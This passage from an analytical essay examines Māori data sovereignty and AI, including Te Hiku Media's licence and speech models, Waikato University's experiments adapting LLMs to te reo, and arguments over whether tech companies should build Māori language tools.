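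The best reason to welcome the companies' tools is that they may help people learn te reo. Taiuru pointed out that learners can use them at home and anywhere in the world, and that young people barely used the language on social media until the platforms supported it. He had written in his earlier article that waiting lists for lessons can last years. Even Jones told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages.

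A benefit to learners doesn't show that the companies were entitled to the data, since a company could ask first and still build the tool. But asking takes time, and if the answer is no, learners go without. It is also unclear whom to ask. Te Hiku's board represents five tribes, but many others speak te reo. Apanui, who heads the government's language body, sounds resigned to the technology, while Leoni wants the data kept at home. The essay argues that it is up to Māori to decide, but its published extracts don't settle how they would do so.

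Taiuru's statements only partly support the companies. He wrote that AI could only enhance te reo, not colonise it, because missionaries had already colonised it. In the same article, however, he warned that AI could colonise the language if developers did not design it with Māori. He also told Context that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised". He seems to think that anyone may use the language but that Māori should govern the data.

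### What copyright covers and what Māori principles cover

Existing law protects only part of what Mahelona wants to protect. Copyright covers particular works, and in 2023 Context called the rights over data scraped for AI a legal grey area. The Māori data sovereignty principles cover much more. They date from 2018, four years before Whisper, and the Open University lists six, including authority, guardianship and a duty to record where data came from.

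| | Copyright | Māori data sovereignty principles |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | A particular text, song or recording | Māori data generally, from its collection to its reuse |
| Who decides | The owner, often an author, publisher or broadcaster | Māori, whose collective rights sometimes outweigh an individual's |
| What a user needs | Permission, or a legal exception such as American fair use | Māori authority, and a record of the data's origin and purpose |
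| Force | The owner can sue | Moral and political, unless a law or contract adopts them |

Suppose a broadcaster recorded an elder's story in 1992 and owns the copyright. Copyright law would let it license the recording to OpenAI without consulting the elder's tribe, but the principles would give the tribe a say. A court might also excuse a company's scraping as fair use even if the company had ignored all the principles. The principles let Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted.

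Taiuru notes that the tribunal that hears Treaty of Waitangi claims has ruled te reo a treasure the Treaty protects. But OpenAI is not a party to the Treaty, and Taiuru sees no breach in the mere use of te reo.

### Māori statements in 2026

In June, Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026) reported concern about the unauthorised use of recordings of traditional Māori instruments. It argued that conventional intellectual property law can't adequately protect prayers, genealogies and te reo resources, and said some unnamed experts want Indigenous data licences that recognise collective ownership. It also reported calls for the government to modernise copyright and privacy law, and for companies to be more open about their training data and obtain meaningful consent.

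The comparison with land came up again in November. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, described a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig at the Indigenous Tech Summit. Craig linked the surveying, mapping and taking of Māori land to the way companies gather data now. Like Mahelona, she expects these companies to sell Māori knowledge back to Māori.

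Craig told Hill that people at Papawai Marae, in the Wairarapa district, are working out how to bring back data about their land and water that others have taken, and store it on their own land. That could give them control over the files and their future use, but it would not remove anything from a model already trained on a copy.

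## Who should build Māori language models, and whether they can

Mahelona thinks the people who build captioning, transcription and chatbot tools in te reo should come from the community. "Indigenous people should be the leaders of Indigenous language technologies," he told Tech Won't Save Us in 2023. He accepted that a community might rent servers from a cloud provider, and that the provider would profit, but he thinks the community should gather the data, decide what to build and earn the income.

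### Why he would not leave it to the companies

Mahelona says big companies add small languages to win government contracts. Microsoft and Google compete to supply government offices, and a company has an extra selling point at contract renewal if it can claim that all its products also work in te reo or Samoan. For that purpose, the language support only has to seem good enough to a buyer who may not speak the language.

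He then said ChatGPT's te reo is "not good enough", a rare verdict from him. He said the program "thinks in English" and produces convincing Hawaiian and te reo. He gave no example and said in the same interview that he isn't fluent in te reo, so this is an opinion rather than an assessment. At about the same time, Te Taka Keegan called ChatGPT's te reo scarily good. The two views don't flatly contradict each other, because text can be convincing and still have underlying English habits, which would worry both men.

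Mahelona gave a more concrete example from speech recognition. He said OpenAI offered a language through Whisper's paid service once the word error rate fell below 50%. Whisper's best early version got more than a third of the words wrong in Māori, which would have met that threshold, but no broadcaster could publish an elder's interview with that many errors.

By 2026 several chatbots were writing fluent standard Māori. Mahelona's argument implies that companies will stop at mediocre, but they don't seem to have done so with written te reo. His argument is stronger for the speech of one tribe's elders, because no government contract is likely to depend on a model handling it.

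Mahelona would prefer many small models, each made for a particular people and purpose, to one model that does everything. He wants phone owners to be able to replace Siri with an assistant that speaks the Polynesian languages, English and Pidgin, and he wants laws that make companies open up their devices.

He also wants communities to bargain harder. He said Hawaiians spent a six-figure sum helping the language app Duolingo offer Hawaiian, and he thought part of the subscription income should go to Hawaiian immersion preschools. If Duolingo refused, he would rather put half a million dollars or more into an app made by Hawaiians. That would keep the income in Hawaiʻi, but the new app would start without Duolingo's audience, and someone would have to keep paying for it.

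Te Hiku would not simply arrive and build Hawaiian tools, because Mahelona thinks that would repeat what colonisers do. He would rather lend other communities computing time and tell them which experiments failed.

### A plan that includes the companies

The Microsoft-sponsored paper behind Mahelona's 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 proposes something quite different. In *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*, Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025) tested five models, one of them Microsoft's, on seven languages, including Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl. A communications firm carried out the research, and the Inter-American Development Bank published the paper.

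The models gave apparently correct answers to 54% of the questions. They scored 2.4 out of 10 for correct expression and 2.3 for understanding the question. All five models date from around 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots.

Lucas and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of text online. Basque has 20 times as many Wikipedia articles as Quechua, despite having a tenth as many speakers. They report a 91% correlation between a language's presence on Wikipedia and the models' performance, though from only a handful of languages. They propose 21 strategies, including putting more text online, and an international consortium to carry them out that would include technology companies.

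The episode's notes describe a discussion of the problems that arise when big technology companies bring their "solutions" to Indigenous languages. They don't quote Mahelona on the paper, but his earlier statements show where he would probably disagree. The paper wants more openly available text, whereas he thinks open data mostly helps people who already have computers and engineers. "Open doesn't always work for us," Mahelona wrote on his 2022 slides. He compared taking artefacts for museums in the eighteenth century with putting data into Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recordings. (That is harsh on Common Voice, whose volunteers choose to contribute.)

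The paper raises a difficulty for Mahelona. If a chatbot's quality depends on the text available online, and a community keeps its best te reo private, companies will have only the rest to train on. Learners may use the resulting chatbots anyway.

### What the Kaitiakitanga Licence requires

Te Hiku's alternative to open access is the Kaitiakitanga Licence, which Mahelona calls "affirmative action for open source". When Te Hiku began building its tools, he said, more than ten people who weren't Māori asked to use them, while Māori were not lining up. He wanted Māori to use the tools first, so that outsiders with more money and training would not get all the early benefit.

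The licence has several versions. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other programs use its language models. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers its transcription tool. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses that Te Hiku forbids. Together, the main terms are:

- Te Hiku remains the guardian of its tools, and may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values.
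- People who submit recordings remain the guardians of them. They may let Te Hiku use the recordings to improve its service, but they don't have to.
- Users of the language service may not use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech. They must sign a legally binding agreement.
- Nobody may reuse the licence itself without Te Hiku's approval.

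If a school uploads an interview with a pupil's grandmother, it gets a transcript, remains the guardian of the recording, and decides whether Te Hiku may use it for improvements. A company would break the terms if it ran a thousand hours of radio through the same tool to make training data for a chatbot.

But an agreement binds only the people who accept it, so it can't stop a company from scraping Māori recordings from YouTube. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law.

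The wording can also restrict people whom Mahelona would want to help. Te Hiku Media treats any attempt to build Māori data sets and language models with its transcription tool as a violation, and the sentence that says so makes no exception for Māori. Another tribe that wanted to transcribe its archive with the tool and train its own model on the transcripts would therefore need Te Hiku's permission. Te Hiku might well agree, and it calls the licence a work in progress, but a broadcaster would still be making the decision for another tribe.

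When the interviewer asked Mahelona how Te Hiku could keep Māori in control and still let people use its tools widely, he replied, "I don't know," and said Te Hiku needed help.

With Te Hiku's permission, a government lab also uses the licence by default for material containing Māori knowledge, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

### What Te Hiku achieved in speech

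Speech recognition is the best evidence that a small Māori organisation can build its own tools. In 2018, Te Hiku's volunteers recorded over 300 hours of speech in ten days. Mahelona recalled that Mozilla needed about five months to collect a thousand hours of English. That is roughly a fifth of Te Hiku's daily rate, even though English has far more speakers.

Te Hiku later trained a bilingual model for people who switch between Māori and New Zealand English. Mahelona says the training took a little over a week on one A100, a specialist graphics processor, and used 2,000 to 3,000 hours of recordings. Duncan and colleagues report that Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the largest versions of Whisper.

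The team tested its models on Te Taumata, a benchmark it made from its own archive. This contains about ten hours of speech from 37 people, ranging from native-speaking elders to speakers under 30. The word error rate fell from 27% for the first version to 10%. (Mahelona's figure of about 15% for the 2018 model presumably came from an easier test.)

Outsiders can't check the result because Te Hiku has not released Te Taumata. It keeps the recordings private to protect the community's control over them, which also stops companies from training on the test. Much of the training data for Te Hiku's model came from the same archive as the test, so the model had probably learned from similar voices and recording conditions, which would give it an advantage over Whisper. The test also over-represents speech from the far north, so it can't show how well the model handles other tribes' speech.

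As the model improved on elders' speech, its scores on FLEURS got worse. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS lacks such speech, and the benchmark's faults do make it a poor test. But the model may also have become more specialised, since it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed Māori and English. Te Hiku accepted those losses because elders' speech was its priority, but developers of a service for learners might not.

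It is also unclear how far Te Hiku is ahead of Whisper. Mahelona said in 2023 that Whisper "can't do Māori". The Waikato University report *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* found that a later version produced "very good results", so its researchers did not fine-tune it.

In their short sample, a sentence of 18 words, Whisper split one word in two, ran two others together and left out the last three. That makes seven errors, a word error rate of 39%, even ignoring macrons and hyphens. One sentence can't settle how accurate Whisper is, but this one doesn't support calling it "very good".

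Te Hiku had outside help. Its first recogniser used Mozilla's free software, its later one used software from the chip company Nvidia, and a government ministry funded the benchmark work. Kukutai told The Spinoff that "true transformation" lies outside the government system, but Te Hiku's experience suggests that a community can take public money and still control its data.

### What Waikato's researchers got from text

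The Waikato report describes an attempt at something closer to a Māori-run chatbot. The researchers mostly used consumer graphics cards with 11 to 24 gigabytes of memory so that they could run everything on their own campus. Meta, by contrast, trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 specialist processors, which would cost $400 million to $480 million at the report's price of $25,000 to $30,000 each.

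The researchers therefore had to adapt models that companies had already trained. They saved memory by storing each parameter less precisely. At 32 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, but at 4 bits they take up 3.5. A Llama 2 model of that size ran in five or six gigabytes, because a running model also needs working memory. Fine-tuning took 13 or 14 gigabytes, which fitted on the larger cards.

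Finding good data was harder. The team needed many questions with good answers to teach a model to answer questions in te reo, but it had no high-quality set in Māori. It ran part of an English set through Google Translate, although a native speaker had judged such translations poor. It also made artificial pairs from theses written in Māori by treating one sentence as the question and the next as the answer, though a sentence in a thesis rarely answers the one before it.

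These choices probably explain many of the failures. The model that gave the right year for the Treaty of Waitangi but named India and Asia as the parties was a fine-tuned Llama 2. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English, and its small Māori training set seems to have taught it to imitate sentences about a treaty without reliably getting the facts right. When the researchers asked about the benefits of school, it started a sentence and then repeated "momo" ("type") over and over.

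Another model, InternLM2, translated the questions instead of answering them. When asked to write a karakia to open a meeting, it replied, "send us a prayer for the general meeting". The researchers suspected that training it on plain Māori text had erased some of its ability to reason. They next trained it on a set that included translation exercises, which may have taught it to translate whatever it received. A translation model trained on English couldn't handle macrons and wrote "tngata" for "tāngata" (people).

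The team then stopped retraining the models and tried retrieval. Retrieval software cuts a document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

A model called NeMo gave reasonable answers this way, but Llama 3.1 did not. When asked what a korowai (a cloak) is for, Llama 3.1 answered "He tiakareti", which seems to mean "a chocolate". But the software that chose passages for the models apparently had no Māori vocabulary, so it may have chosen the wrong ones.

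The report's summary gives NeMo's accuracy with retrieval as 82%, but the experiments don't support that figure. The researchers listed only five questions for the article they used, and no number of correct answers out of five equals 82%.

The models did better on narrower tasks, which fits Mahelona's preference for small, specialised models. One model was almost perfect at replacing doubled vowels with macrons, turning "teenaa" into "tēnā". Another was about 98% accurate at telling machine-translated Māori from authentic text, which could help clean training data. However, the machine-translated examples all came from a set of instructions for chatbots, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the subject matter.

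The newest models in the report date from mid-2024, so the failures it describes don't show what Māori developers could do now. BYOL had more success in 2026, when its adapted models beat ordinary open ones on a Māori-language test of cause and effect.

### Why a chatbot is harder to build on Mahelona's terms

Te Hiku's archive is large for te reo but tiny compared with the data used to train a chatbot. Te Taumata has roughly 8,500 words per hour of speech. At that rate, a full transcript of Te Hiku's 3,500 hours of speech from native speakers would come to about 30 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on over 15 trillion tokens. Even if each Māori word took two tokens, the archive would be only about 1/250,000 of that.

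Te Hiku could therefore train a speech recogniser on its own data, but not a general chatbot. For a chatbot, it would have to start with a model that someone else had trained on far more text, probably including text from the web. That would raise much the same objection that led Te Hiku to refuse Whisper. In 2023 Mahelona said Te Hiku was "thinking about" LLMs, but he didn't say whether it would build on someone else's model.

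Retrieval would avoid part of the problem. A tribe could keep its documents on its own computers and withdraw any of them at any time, which is much harder once a model has been trained on them. But a company's model would still write the answers, and its tendencies would affect the te reo in them.

### Working with companies on narrower projects

Keegan's team at Waikato built its synthetic voice from under eight hours of recordings, with a gift from Google. A synthetic voice needs much less data than a speech recogniser because it only has to reproduce one way of speaking, while a recogniser has to process many. Mahelona objects to companies taking data and selling the resulting product. A gift to a university team need not involve either, as long as the company gains no claim on the recordings or the voice.

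In 2026, Google worked with the Māori Language Commission on place names in Google Maps. This was a different arrangement, since Google owns the product and the commission contributes its knowledge of te reo. Place names suit this kind of project because experts can check each one before millions of people use it, which they couldn't do with every answer from a chatbot.

Mahelona warned in 2023 that people make poor decisions because they feel flattered to work with Google. He advised communities to set terms and leave if a company rejects those terms. A community that wants a chatbot has much weaker alternatives if it leaves than Te Hiku had when it refused Whisper. In August 2026, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported a new partnership that aims to make tikanga, or Māori customs and protocols, central to AI.
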